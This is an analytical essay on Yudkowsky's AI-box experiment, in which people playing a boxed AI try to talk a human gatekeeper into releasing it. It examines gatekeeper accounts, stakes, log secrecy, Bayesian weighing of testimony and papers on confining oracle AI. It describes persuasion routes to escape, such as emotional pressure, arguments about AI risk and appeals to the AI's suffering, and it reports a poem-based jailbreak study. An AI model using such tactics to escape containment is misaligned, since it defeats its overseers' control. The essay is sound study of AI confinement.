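Half an hour into the game, Dorikka told the AI that, from a gatekeeper's point of view, this was two wasted hours. Dorikka seems to have been unaffected by the game, but the gatekeepers who gave in describe a much harder experience. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch typed the words that released the AI, then lay face down on the desk and didn't move until Ra, the AI player, knocked on the door. Datawitch still could not quite believe it, and concluded that if Ra could do this, other people probably could too. Tuxedage, another AI player, spent nearly as long making sure that his gatekeeper, SoundLogic, was all right as he had spent persuading him. SoundLogic said that the method Tuxedage had not used would have worked, but would have left him seriously upset with Tuxedage for a long time.

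The strain affected the winners too. pinkgothic was physically shaking at the end and resolved never to do it again. One reader of Tuxedage's report, however, was baffled that words in a chat window could cause such strain when both people knew the story was made up.

In the same comments, somebody asked SoundLogic whether he stood by his decision. He first said he wasn't sure and was more interested in how he would feel in a week or so. Later, after a fair bit of thought, he said he did not stand by it. He would not call it a momentary lapse, because it had lasted quite a while. He suggested that Tuxedage had put him through a phase of wanting to let the AI out.

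SoundLogic and Tarwedge are the only gatekeepers whose reasons are on record in any detail, and neither describes reaching a settled belief that the AI should go free. This would offer little reassurance with a real AI, because the gatekeeper could not reverse the decision a week later.

### The conversations nobody can read

Two logs are a tiny sample, and they became public only because the players were willing to show them. A reader pointed pinkgothic to a third log, in which the AI player tried to annoy the gatekeeper into giving up, but its creator said the method had never won.

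The published logs may also be unusually tame. pinkgothic had collected personal information about Tarwedge in case it was needed, and was glad not to use it, since it would probably have backfired. If it had come up, Tarwedge might not have agreed to publish the log. The two decided to release it only later, so it does show how they talked when they expected privacy. One player in the 2024 game said that they had written a lot they would not want posted, and that the conversation would have gone differently without privacy.

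The unpublished arguments could also be less impressive than their reputation. D_Alex, a forum user, suspected that Tuxedage and others withheld their logs because they were embarrassed by how weak the winning argument looked in retrospect. When another reader offered an extra $100 for a win with a published log, Tuxedage said he would probably never release his logs unless someone offered a truly absurd sum. Between them, he and Yudkowsky played the AI in most of the known releases, and neither has published a log.

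## Why gatekeepers agreed to release the AI

Most of the winning conversations are private, so people have had to guess why the gatekeepers gave in. They have proposed roughly six explanations, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it were the main reason |
|---|---|
| The AI player overcame a firm resolve to refuse | Releases even when the gatekeeper had a lot to lose |
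| The gatekeeper had little reason to refuse | Releases when a few dollars were at stake, refusals when thousands were |
| The AI player argued that news of a release would make people take AI risk seriously | Releases by people who feared AI and cared little about defending boxes |
| The gatekeeper already shared the AI player's beliefs | Releases inside Yudkowsky's circle, refusals outside it |
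| The story and the duty to keep talking drew the gatekeeper in | Releases in long, absorbing games, refusals by gatekeepers who stepped outside the story |
| The players colluded, the AI player paid a bribe, or somebody lied | AI players who win whenever they choose to |

### Guessing the trick

Many people look for a single clever line that persuaded the gatekeepers. In his 2008 essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky mentions two popular guesses, that the AI threatened to destroy the world once it got out unless the gatekeeper released it immediately, and that it offered the gatekeeper a trillion dollars. He replies that the gatekeeper would probably just keep saying "No". He thinks people grab at such answers because they dislike having none, and he asks whether they could get out of the box that way themselves.

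The published refusal supports him, since Dorikka kept the AI in despite a bribe and a threat of torture.

One reader of the essay tried to find the method by elimination. The reader argued that no method can work on every gatekeeper, because a rock sitting on the "don't let him out" button would win as gatekeeper. Yudkowsky couldn't have a general power over human minds, or his institute would never worry about finding donors. He couldn't have a sound argument for release, since it would have persuaded him too, and then he wouldn't see the weakness of gatekeepers as a problem. He also couldn't rely on a mistake that other people in the field would miss. The reader's best remaining guess was a threat to torture simulated people.

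Other readers pointed out that a human player cannot simulate anyone, and that Yudkowsky had hours to try different approaches on one person. If so, he didn't need a method that works on everyone, or an argument that would still persuade the gatekeeper after a week of thought.

Yudkowsky's reply is a good answer to people who propose a tactic, but a weaker one to people who think the gatekeepers didn't strongly want to refuse, because such gatekeepers might not keep saying "No".

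### Money and motive

In 2002, a gatekeeper who released the AI gave up $10 or $20. Some onlookers thought this was an obvious reason to refuse, while others thought it was too little to matter.

The best evidence on this point comes from Carl Shulman, the only gatekeeper known to have released Yudkowsky in a game with large stakes. He recalled that the stakes in those later games were more than a hundred times those in 2002. In a forum comment, Shulman wrote that he had gone in intending not to care about the money, because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought Yudkowsky couldn't win against anyone with a meaningful motive outside the game, such as money or status. In his view, Yudkowsky became overconfident after winning their game, which led to his two losses. Shulman said he would bet against Yudkowsky in a high-stakes game with a random opponent, even if the opponent's only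 motive was to get credit online for holding out.

Yudkowsky seems to agree at least in part. When a reader asked about playing against a billionaire such as Sergey Brin, he answered that such a person would be much less willing to lose the money than someone who had proposed the bet himself, and that higher-stakes games were already hard enough.

The recorded games also suggest, though weakly, that gatekeepers are less likely to release the AI when they have more money to lose. Yudkowsky's five games are too few to show an effect of money, but adding other players' games with recorded stakes brings the total to ten. In five of these, the gatekeeper stood to lose hundreds or thousands of dollars by releasing the AI, and one did so. In the other five, there was no money at stake or at most a $20 prize, and three gatekeepers released the AI. If the stakes made no difference and four of the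 ten gatekeepers would have released the AI regardless, the high-stakes group would include at most one of those four 26% of the time.

Two more of Tuxedage's wins could change even this, because he didn't report their stakes but had by then raised his price to $6,000 for a win. If both gatekeepers paid the full price, three of the seven high-stakes gatekeepers gave in.

Other conditions changed along with the stakes. In 2002 Yudkowsky played people who advocated keeping AI in a box, whereas his high-stakes opponents were merely curious. He also played his last game after a painful loss.

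A simple inequality shows why money matters to the interpretation. Suppose that a gatekeeper releases the AI when

*P* + *C* > *M* + *R*.

A gatekeeper releases the AI when the force of what the AI player says, plus anything else he gains from saying yes, such as satisfied curiosity or a better story, outweighs the money he would lose, his pride and his resolve to refuse. One release at $10 shows that the persuasion and other gains together were worth more to him than $10 plus his pride and resolve. If he was as determined as he said, the persuasion or the other gains must have been large, but if he was not, either could have been tiny. Shulman was indifferent to the money, so it counted for almost nothing in his decision despite the thousands of dollars on offer.

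But even with *M* and *R* at zero, something must still lead a gatekeeper to agree. Shulman wanted to see the methods, but he could have seen them and still refused. His curiosity explains why he played and listened, but it doesn't fully explain why he released the AI.

Some gatekeepers may have released the AI partly because they understood their task differently from others. One reader asked whether the gatekeeper has to say honestly what he would do in a real situation, or is just playing to win ten dollars. The reader thought an AI player would easily win the honest version. The rules allow either approach, since the gatekeeper does not have to justify a refusal. A gatekeeper who answered honestly could therefore lose to an argument that one playing for money would ignore.

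Another commenter accused Shulman of not taking the game seriously, saying he should have played a guard for whom the stakes were enormous. Somebody else defended him, arguing that a side bet gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even if he decides that release would be best for the imagined world. A game without stakes is therefore the most realistic kind, provided the gatekeeper can really pretend. Shulman added that a real gatekeeper would have real reasons both to release the AI and to refuse. A $5,000 bet adds only a reason to refuse, so the refusals in high-stakes games are not a clean test of what a real gatekeeper would do.

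### An argument about the game itself

A friend of Arepo suggested that Yudkowsky had won by using the fact that he was not an AI. The suggested argument has three premises: the gatekeeper doesn't want people to create an AI of this kind; a gatekeeper who doesn't want this should make it less likely; and letting Yudkowsky out would make it less likely, because even a closely guarded AI would look dangerous. The gatekeeper should therefore let him out. Arepo thought the second and third premises were hard to resist, and that Yudkowsky's choice of opponents might select for people who would accept the first.

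A reader of Yudkowsky's essay independently arrived at much the same idea. In that version, the AI player first convinces the gatekeeper that a badly made AI could destroy the world, then points out that news of a release would push researchers to build AI more carefully. Another reader, who had been wondering what it would take to make them release the AI, said this would probably be enough.

It isn't clear that the rules permit this argument. Yudkowsky's protocol forbids the AI player to offer "any real-world considerations", such as payments. The reader who would have given in to the argument thought the rule covered only tangible benefits to the gatekeeper. Another reader, who had proposed the argument earlier, said that the experiment was meant to test whether a clever enough being could produce an argument the gatekeeper had not anticipated, and that this was one. Yudkowsky has said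 that he did not bribe the other player or otherwise violate the spirit of the experiment, which would be hard to reconcile with a win by this argument.

DanielLC replied to Arepo that Yudkowsky and his gatekeepers would all have to mislead the public, and that Yudkowsky was extremely averse to lying. DanielLC also asked why Yudkowsky would need to convince a gatekeeper that boxes fail when the experiment was meant to show that. Arepo answered that the real audience was the onlookers. The players would not have had to lie outright, but they would have let people believe something untrue about how the gatekeeper came to release the AI.

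A gatekeeper who advocates boxes would also damage his own cause by acting on this argument. Shulman still supported boxing after his game, particularly for systems only modestly smarter than humans, and he said that most people he had talked to at Yudkowsky's institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also supported it. He cited his own release of the AI as proof that Yudkowsky had no argument against boxing that convinces everyone.

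The published games show that an argument about the purpose of the game is neither necessary nor sufficient to get the AI released. MileyCyrus made one and got Dorikka to accept some lottery numbers, but not to release the AI. pinkgothic won by relying on the AI's suffering within the story. Neither log rules out that Russell or McFadzean gave in for the sake of the cause in 2002.

### Shared beliefs

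Even an argument made within the role-play may need a sympathetic listener. Under Yudkowsky's default rules, the gatekeeper's character knows the AI project very well and knows at least as much about the Singularity, the expected point at which machines overtake human intelligence, as the person playing the role. Yudkowsky played against people who already had views on the Singularity. He doubted that the billionaires would have the background knowledge to role-play the conversation.

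A commenter under Tuxedage's report described how such a background could make someone easier to persuade. There are endless considerations for and against release, but the AI player mentions only the good results of letting the AI out and the bad results of keeping it in. A listener who has learned to weigh each result by its probability and add them up may forget that the list is incomplete.

For example, suppose release has a 10% chance of a benefit worth 100 points and a 5% chance of one worth 200, but also a 20% chance of a disaster that costs 1,000. The expected value is 10 + 10 − 200, or −180. If the AI player mentions only the benefits, a gatekeeper who considers nothing else gets +20 and opens the box. The commenter thought a reasonable person without this training would have ignored the calculation.

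Somebody replied that reasonable people would fall for something else, such as the argument that it is unchristian or illiberal to imprison a being that has done nothing wrong. This seems right, and pinkgothic won with an argument of that kind. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, was a role-playing partner of someone outside the LessWrong community.

The commenter who recalled what seems to be Corwin's series of games thought that the gatekeepers had probably all come from outside the community, and that hostile AIs had got out faster on average than the others. If this is accurate, and nearly all the gatekeepers did release the AI, they hardly needed to share the AI player's beliefs to do so. But the recollection is too doubtful to rely on, so Tarwedge's game is better evidence, even though it is a single case.

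The gatekeepers' own estimates also suggest that agreeing with Yudkowsky about the danger did not make them much easier to beat. SoundLogic and Tarwedge had both expected to hold out against a real boxed AI, and both released the AI. Alexei was almost sure that he would lose to a superhuman AI, but he refused to release it. Datawitch was certain that a superhuman AI could break out, and gave in. These estimates cover only what gatekeepers believed an AI could do, and a gatekeeper might share the AI player's values without sharing that belief.

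### Immersion and the duty to keep talking

A member of the Something Awful forums, quoted by Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, said he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. A gatekeeper who played like this would be very hard to persuade. The people who gave in played differently, and some rules encouraged them to. Under Tuxedage's version, the gatekeeper has to reply to the AI player, who doesn't have to reply back. Tuxedage suspected that good novelists would make strong AI players because they can make people sympathise with a character. He did not believe any easy trigger would work on everybody, but he thought a particular person might have a difficult one.

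The length of the games alone does not explain why gatekeepers gave in. The three releases of known length took about two and a half, four and four hours. Among the refusals, gatekeepers held out for two, two and a half, and five hours.

The gatekeeper's attitude to the story fits the results better. Dorikka joked and stepped out of the story, and the anonymous gatekeeper of September 2013 worked to disrupt Tuxedage's script. Both kept the AI in. Tarwedge stayed in character and released it. SoundLogic also released it, although the AI player's clumsy change of tactics had broken his immersion halfway through, when he was close to giving in. Most of this comes from accounts the players gave after they knew the result, and those who lost may remember being more absorbed than they were.

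The gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage in January 2013 is a clear exception. They did not type "No" while reading other pages, but they still refused to release the AI. They wrote that they had treated the game as a battle of wits for bragging rights, which turned out to be entirely the wrong perspective. Tuxedage exploited a weakness they knew they had but never expected to matter. They found the game emotionally wrecking and did not want to play again any time soon. Bragging rights may have been enough to motivate the refusal, which would fit Shulman's remark that status is as good a motive as money.

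Arepo suggested that the time limit helps the AI player too, since the gatekeeper has to say yes or no at the end. DanielLC replied that the gatekeeper could say "not yet", and the protocol supports him, since two hours is only a minimum. He also noted that people can implant false memories in others and use hypnosis to dull pain, so he didn't find it implausible that somebody could make a gatekeeper want, for a few seconds, to release an AI. SoundLogic's change of mind lasted longer than that, but it also wore off. A temporary change of mind is enough for the AI player to win, because the game ends as soon as the gatekeeper lets the AI out.

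### Staged wins

The simplest explanation is that the AI player didn't persuade the gatekeeper, but paid him privately or agreed on the result with him to help the cause of AI safety. One of Datawitch's readers pointed out that such a bribe could be small, because the gatekeeper would only have to tell people that he let the AI out, and wouldn't have to live with a dangerous machine afterwards.

Yudkowsky's two losses are evidence against collusion. Shulman asked why Yudkowsky, if he had won the earlier games by colluding, would then play two more for large sums and lose both. To Shulman, this showed that Yudkowsky had wrongly believed he could win, and that he had no "persuasive superpower". Yudkowsky also had little reason to lose on purpose, since he stood to collect thousands of dollars by winning and, by his own account, the losses hurt him badly.

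Yudkowsky's losses are evidence that he was sincere. They are weaker evidence about the motives of the 2002 gatekeepers, who could have chosen, without any deal, to let him win out of generosity to him or the cause. He could also have lost deliberately to make his wins look genuine, but that would have been a poor way to convince people, especially as he never added the losses to his page about the experiment.

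There is some direct evidence about Tuxedage's win over SoundLogic, because a reader checked the logs and found no bribe. Any bribe must have been made outside them. One of Datawitch's readers proposed a more systematic check, in which a trusted third party would read each log and say publicly whether the AI player bribed the gatekeeper and whether the gatekeeper released the AI to spread the word about AI safety. Nobody has done this for Yudkowsky's games.

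### Which explanations would apply to a real AI

Several of these causes could have worked in the same game. A curious gatekeeper with $10 at stake listens more openly than one who fears losing $5,000, becomes more absorbed in the story, and so is more likely to be persuaded by an argument from shared beliefs. SoundLogic played out of curiosity about what might persuade him, which he could not have found out by ignoring the arguments. A combination of causes fits the record better than any single one, but it doesn't show how much the AI player's skill contributed.

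If the wins were staged, or came from a bribe or a false report, they are not evidence about real AIs. Wins that came from the argument about the game itself would also be little evidence, because that argument works only if the gatekeeper knows that release is harmless and that only the news of it will have any effect. A gatekeeper who gave in because he had nothing to lose is almost no evidence of what one would do if he believed a mistake could kill him.

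But a real AI could also benefit from curiosity, shared beliefs and the pull of a long conversation. People build a boxed AI to ask it questions, so its gatekeeper would have a duty to keep talking and would probably want to hear the answers. One forum user expected that if they ever lost as gatekeeper, it would be from too much curiosity about what the other player would say next. They thought a superhuman AI limited to one sentence would have less chance against them than Yudkowsky would, because they would be less willing to indulge their curiosity when the stakes were colossal.

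The designers of a real box could also remove some of the advantages that people had when they played the AI. They could withhold personal information about the gatekeeper to make it harder for the AI to tailor its arguments. They could also require a second gatekeeper to agree to the release, one who reads only the transcripts and whose existence they hide from both the AI and the first gatekeeper. The second gatekeeper would not have to reply and could take as long as they liked.

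Shared beliefs are harder to remove, because the people in charge of a dangerous AI ought to understand the danger. Another forum user wrote an argument for such people that contained no threats or promises. The user argued that somebody will eventually build an AI without a box, that it will take over the world, and that only a free AI can prevent this. The boxed AI is more likely to be friendly, the user continued, because its makers were careful enough to use a box, so releasing it makes human extinction less likely. A gatekeeper who already worried about AI might accept most of this, though one who didn't would reject the first step. The argument is weak because using a box also shows that the makers did not know whether their AI was safe.

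## What a secret demonstration can establish

Outsiders can only guess whether an argument like that one has ever worked, because most players keep their conversations private. When a mailing-list member called Zero Powers asked to see the two conversations from 2002, Yudkowsky replied that they were still secret and that this was "part of the point".

### Reasons to keep the conversations secret

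His main reason was that readers would read the transcript and say they wouldn't have been convinced. Readers who don't know what happened to the gatekeeper find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. The one published release shows that he had a point. The reader who said under pinkgothic's report that they would never do what Tarwedge did had begun by recalling this objection.

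A reader who could resist the argument in a log may still be wrong to think they would have won. One commenter under Tuxedage's report explained that people who can defeat one tactic come to think they can defeat the person using it, who would have tried something else on them. Tuxedage had tailored a high share of his arguments to SoundLogic, so his log would be a poor test of how well anyone else would resist him.

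The secrecy in Yudkowsky's protocol also means that neither player needs to worry about embarrassment over the AI player's trickery or the gatekeeper's obstinacy. It probably affects the result too. A commenter on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* argued that if both players expected the log to appear online, the AI player would hold back personal material, and the gatekeeper would have a huge incentive not to become known as the sucker who gave in. Shulman thought such a motive was enough to beat Yudkowsky. If so, an open trial is a harder test for the AI player than a closed one.

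The remaining reason to keep the logs private is that the methods might do harm. In his reply to Zero Powers, Yudkowsky added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", a root password being one that gives full control of a computer. He was probably joking, since he later denied having any special trick. But if Tuxedage published the disturbing method that he never had to use on SoundLogic, other players might copy it. Another forum user worried that some methods were harmful to know and that publishing the logs would make LessWrong look bad. Outsiders can't tell which of these worries keeps a particular log private.

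### Reasons to publish them

Nobody can learn to resist a method that is kept secret. In a forum thread he started, Byzantine Laser wanted a list of the winning tactics as a starting point for preventing them. Arenamontanus replied that such a list would contain only what unaugmented humans can think of, so relying on it would be a bit like chimps designing a trap for humans. He allowed that chimps and humans share some limitations, so a list would be of some use.

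One of Tuxedage's readers rejected the main argument for secrecy and called the secrecy obscurantism. He could easily admit that some other gatekeeper might be persuaded, whether or not he would have given in himself. He argued that the more varied the persuasive arguments were, the less wise it would look to put anybody in that job. He compared this to the case against dictators. People accept that power corrupts, even if they think themselves exempt, and nobody would try to persuade them by refusing to say how it corrupts.

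His argument seems stronger than Yudkowsky's for an audience deciding how to guard a real AI, but Yudkowsky's is stronger for persuading one person who insists that it couldn't happen to them.

Yudkowsky's reason for secrecy also doesn't apply well to later players. Datawitch explained that Yudkowsky hadn't wanted to have to defeat every challenger before people conceded the point, but nobody expects that of Datawitch and Ra. When Datawitch wrote that the rules forbade discussing the game, a reader answered that the two players could change the rules. Datawitch then gave a different reason, that the log contained private things.

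Secrecy can also add to the winner's reputation. After losing, Datawitch concluded that Ra's success lent "some small credibility" to the other things Ra talks about. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky reprinted forum posts by people who had heard only the outcome. One called him the scariest person they had come across on the internet, and another suspected either a fake or an evil genius with mind-control powers. A log might have confirmed that impression, or it might equally have shown a tired gatekeeper agreeing for the sake of a good story.

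Scientists have long objected to this kind of secrecy. In a 1942 essay on the norms of science, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that findings belong to the whole community, that secrecy is the opposite of this norm, and that a discoverer may keep only recognition. The winner of a secret trial gets the recognition without sharing the finding. One critic of Yudkowsky's trials wrote that secret protocols are anathema to science, then corrected himself, because the protocol is public and only the data are secret. The public protocol lets anyone run a similar game, but it doesn't let outsiders examine what happened in Yudkowsky's.

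### Taking a gatekeeper's word

Without the data, readers have only testimony, in which a person they may never have met reports that he let the AI out.

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false. A gatekeeper releasing the AI would not be a miracle, since no law of nature prevents it. Hume's example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports he heard of frost fits better. Hume thought the prince reasoned well in demanding strong testimony, because nothing in his own climate resembled frost, even though he was wrong about it. Somebody who cannot imagine being talked into releasing the AI is in much the same position.

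Hume also listed reasons to distrust witnesses, including that they are few or have an interest in what they report. The gatekeepers who gave in are few, and some of them wanted people to take the dangers of AI more seriously. Two people disagreed about how confidently to rule out a lie. One, who knew Tuxedage, put the odds against fabrication at 100,000 to one or more. The other replied that he wouldn't give such odds even for someone he had known intimately for years.

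More assurances from the same people help only a little. In a comment on *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), a critical post on LessWrong, JGWeissman relied on Yudkowsky's own denial of bribery. The denial is some evidence, because Yudkowsky would be worse off if anyone caught him lying. But it gives people who already doubted him no new reason to believe him.

The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker argued in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that a hearer should not simply trust a speaker by default, but should assess whether the speaker is sincere and competent on the matter. A gatekeeper is an excellent witness to having typed the words, but a worse witness to why he typed them. One gatekeeper, SoundLogic, later disowned his decision. A gatekeeper also has no special knowledge of whether other people would have given in. His report is therefore good evidence that a release happened, but much weaker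 evidence that a firm person lost to a strong argument.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a reader is choosing between two hypotheses. Either a skilled human can often talk round people who firmly intend to refuse, or such people practically never give in. The reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 on the first hypothesis, a probability of 20%. Then a gatekeeper reports a release. The reader thinks such a report has a probability of 0.6 if firm people can be talked round and 0.2 if they cannot. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the odds triple:

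1/4 × 3 = 3/4.

Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of about 43%. The report has more than doubled the reader's confidence, but the reader should still think it more likely than not that firm people hold out.

The 0.2 is the probability of a reported release in a world where firm people don't give in. A release could still be reported in that world because some gatekeepers may not have been firm, and some players may have staged the result. The table splits both figures by what a published log would have shown.

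| What the log would show | Probability if firm people can be talked round | Probability if they cannot | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A determined gatekeeper gives in | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 |
| A gatekeeper with little wish to refuse gives in | 0.15 | 0.13 | About 1.2 |
| The players arranged the result | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Total, for a report with no log | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |

The 0.02 is there because a gatekeeper can look more determined on the page than he really was.

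Publishing the log could make the release much stronger evidence or nearly worthless. If the log shows a determined gatekeeper, the odds rise from 1:4 to 5:1, a probability of 83%. If it shows a gatekeeper who was half-hearted from the start, the probability is about 22%, barely above the 20% from before the report. If it shows that the players arranged the result, the probability stays at 20%.

Refusing to publish the winning arguments may support D_Alex's suspicion that they look weak, depending on when the players decided to keep them secret. Yudkowsky and his gatekeepers agreed on secrecy before the game, so they would have withheld a strong argument as well as a weak one, and their refusal is not evidence of either. But they could still agree to publish, so their continued silence might count slightly against them, though they may just be keeping their word.

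The table also suggests that half-hearted gatekeepers may be a bigger problem than the possible lying that people argue about. With the other figures unchanged, ruling out arranged results would raise the ratio only from 3 to 3.7, while ruling out half-hearted gatekeepers would raise it to 6.4. Other invented numbers could reverse this, but the gatekeepers' own accounts contain more signs of curiosity and weak motives than of fraud.

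### Remedies that leave the log private

In July 2002, Hal Finney proposed that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game, which addresses the possibility that the gatekeeper is half-hearted. He hoped the players would publish a transcript of this interview, because the more committed a gatekeeper had sounded, the more impressive his change of mind would be.

The proposed interview might make the gatekeeper firmer as well as show how firm he was, because his pride is at stake once he has told an audience why the AI must stay in the box. It would make a release more convincing but probably rarer. None of the well-documented games since 2002 seems to have included such an interview.

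Announcing a game in advance also guards against selective reporting. Suppose that each game has a 5% chance of ending in release for some uninteresting reason, such as a bored gatekeeper. If players quietly play 20 games, the chance of at least one such release is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and that may be the only game anyone hears about. If they announce a single game, the chance is 5%. Datawitch and Ra didn't announce their game, although they agreed privately that Datawitch would post about it afterwards. That agreement would have protected readers if Datawitch had told them about it before the game, but Datawitch told them afterwards.

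Tuxedage made the most thorough attempt to vouch for a closed trial, in his 2013 game against SoundLogic. He wrote that SoundLogic had been a stranger to him and that chat room regulars could confirm that the two had set the game up fairly. SoundLogic paid $20 to play and lost another $40 by releasing the AI. The money went to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so that nobody could suspect Tuxedage of handing it back. Tuxedage then let a third person, Leotal (also known as MixedNuts), read the log. He had failed to persuade Leotal in his first game as the AI.

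Leotal was a good choice in that he had beaten Tuxedage and knew how hard the game was. But Tuxedage called him only a "sorta independent authority", and they belonged to the same small community. The larger gap is that he vouched for the outcome and for the rules and spirit of the experiment, but gave no opinion on how determined SoundLogic had been. In the worked example, he ruled out the least informative row but did not distinguish between the other two.

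Another forum user noticed that anyone who already gives to the institute can play for free by counting a loss as part of their usual donation. The donation made collusion less likely, but it may also have weakened SoundLogic's reason to refuse.

One of Datawitch's readers proposed that a trusted reader check the log for bribes. The trusted reader could also rate how firmly the gatekeeper argued in the first half-hour and say whether he gave in to the story or to an argument about the game. The answers would give outsiders most of what they could learn from the log, without exposing anyone's private life. They would still be testimony, but from someone who had neither won nor lost.

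Publishing after a delay helps with embarrassment, which fades, but readers can still say they would have held out. Players who plan a delay, unlike pinkgothic and Tarwedge, also know that they are writing for an audience. On the day of the game, they could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. This would prove that the log hadn't been edited later, though not that the conversation was sincere.

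Some players might agree to publish only part of what they know. When a reader asked Tuxedage to reveal his tenth-best argument and everything below it, Tuxedage said he would have to think carefully about revealing the ones he had invented, and that many of his less effective ones were already public. Publishing weaker arguments would help people defend themselves against them, but the winning argument would remain hidden.

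Independent repetitions can add evidence even if nobody publishes a log. In the worked example, a second report with the same likelihood ratio would raise the odds from 3:4 to 9:4, or 69%. This multiplication is valid only if the two reports could not both be misleading for the same reason. Fraud could explain the wins reported by Yudkowsky, Tuxedage and Ra only if all three lied. But if gatekeepers in these circles tend to play out of curiosity and enjoy losing to a clever opponent, that could explain all three people's wins without any lies. The best repetition would therefore use gatekeepers from outside these circles who have their own reasons to refuse to release the AI.

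### When the target is a machine

AI researchers also sometimes withhold a method because it would help people misuse a model. In November 2025, Piercosma Bisconti and colleagues at Icaro Lab in Rome reported that many chatbots would answer dangerous requests written as poems. This was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. Their 20 handwritten poems succeeded 62% of the time on average across 25 models. They withheld the poems for safety and published a harmless imitation about a baker's oven.

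Their finding is also partly testimony, since nobody outside the group can check the 62% without the poems. But they named the models, explained how they scored the answers, and described the kind of trick they used, so a sceptic can write poems and try them on the same models. Sceptics can't test Yudkowsky's method, because he has said only that he did it the hard way.

His worry about hindsight applies here in a different form. A developer who had the 20 poems could block just those poems and announce that the problem was solved, much as a reader of a log might decide that he would have seen through that one argument.

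A model has a large advantage over a human gatekeeper as a subject, because researchers can start a fresh copy for every attempt, with no memory of the last one. A human gatekeeper can be surprised only once, and SoundLogic said after his game that he would now handle such a situation a lot better. Nobody could run that trial again, even if he and Tuxedage published everything.

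## How the experiment came to be cited as evidence

Nobody can repeat the 2002 games with the same gatekeepers, so people who cite them depend on summaries. Some summaries are careful, but others omit the losses or use a handful of games to support a claim the games did not test.

### The first reactions

Yudkowsky announced the trials on 6 July 2002 on the Extropians list, a mailing list for future-technology enthusiasts. In the dialogue that opens the announcement, Yudkowsky has one speaker claim that a mind faster and better than a human one "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". Later versions of the claim omit "probably".

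Hal Finney was impressed, and two days later he told Yudkowsky that a superintelligence should be far better still at convincing people. He also thought two hours had been enough to change both gatekeepers' minds, and Yudkowsky corrected him.

Michael Wiik, who thought the experiment ridiculous, told Yudkowsky that the AI player's first lie could be his promise to follow the rules.

Colin Hales objected to the premise. He told Yudkowsky that a mind can't come to understand people without living in the same world, any more than someone could learn the piano by correspondence without a keyboard, fingers or ears. He argued that an AI raised in a box would therefore know too little about its jailer to argue its way out. An AI that did know enough must have learned it outside, or be a copy of one that had, so it was already free. Yudkowsky replied that people would still propose training an AI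 with outside exposure and then boxing it. Hales still thought the scenario was nice as a game but flawed as a real situation, and that isolation would itself teach an AI to behave badly.

The arrangement Yudkowsky mentioned is now common. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of human writing and then test them in closed environments. Such a model can learn a great deal about what influences people without having lived among them, so Hales's objection is weaker now than in 2002.

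Anders Sandberg, who ten years later co-wrote a paper that cites the trials, wanted to run the experiment as a role-playing scenario. He suggested adding a backstory to strengthen the gatekeeper's motive, and a committee or an audience in the same room. He worried that his own gaming group would be too easy to beat, because they had just accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation. Yudkowsky was interested, but he didn't want people to mix the results with his own, so he asked Sandberg to label any such game as role-playing when he reported it. He wrote that a role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance, and that the AI would probably be free to escape by planting a Trojan horse.

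### From mailing list to legend

By 2008 the story had reached people who knew nothing about the original dispute. Yudkowsky's essay of that year reprinted astonished forum posts about mind control and about typing "No" for two hours. One post compared the AI player's success to the mental powers in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Yudkowsky ran the trials in 2002 to answer people who couldn't imagine being persuaded, but his essay used them as an example of how a determined person can do what looks impossible. This shifted the focus from the weakness of the gatekeepers to the will of the AI player.

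The same essay disclosed the two losses, which made at least one reader more sceptical. Halfway through, he had already decided to offer Yudkowsky odds of 20 to 1, staking $2,000 against $100. He became more sceptical by the end because he had previously heard only about the successes. He learned of the failures from an essay about trying hard, not from the experiment's own page, which is the one scholars cite.

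*Reflections on being an AI in a box*, an October 2008 blog post about one weekend's attempt to re-create the experiment, called it "recently-notorious".

In the thread Byzantine Laser opened, Arenamontanus thought at first that Corwin's games reinforced Yudkowsky's result and showed how hard it is to keep even a persuasive human-level AI locked up. Later in the thread he said somebody ought to run the experiment properly and write it up, ideally in a peer-reviewed paper, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote. He thought this would be useful because a surprising number of AI researchers did not realise that AIs could be tricky to control. But he doubted it would happen, since the people who cared were already convinced and such a paper was unlikely to be "hot".

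Yudkowsky had called the results anecdotal too. Academics cited them anyway.

### Papers on confining AI

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. It cites Yudkowsky's page on the experiment. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also thank Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman, the gatekeeper who released him in one of the later games, so they were in touch with both players in that game.

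Stuart Armstrong used the trials more fully in a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. He writes that Yudkowsky talked his way out in three attempts out of five, "purely through argumentation", against gatekeepers who would have received $10 for refusing. The score is correct, and Armstrong deserves credit for including the losses, although the page he cites doesn't mention them. The rest of the sentence is less reliable. Armstrong gives the same $10 stake for all five games, which hides the possibility that money made the difference, and nobody outside the games knows that argument alone decided them.

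Armstrong then reasons from a human player to a far more capable machine, and concludes that nobody could consider a superintelligent AI safe merely because it is in a box. He still calls giving up on boxes "too extreme a position", in response to the objection that an oracle that will talk its way out is not worth bothering with.

He gives three reasons. A physical box leaves the AI only persuasion and trickery, and in particular keeps it away from factories. Safe oracles are also easier to specify than safe independent AIs, because libertarians, communists and religious groups would give an independent AI different values, but could all agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately. Finally, the owners can add further controls. They could check a random sample of answers, chosen only after the AI has given them, or put the same question to several oracles that cannot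 communicate.

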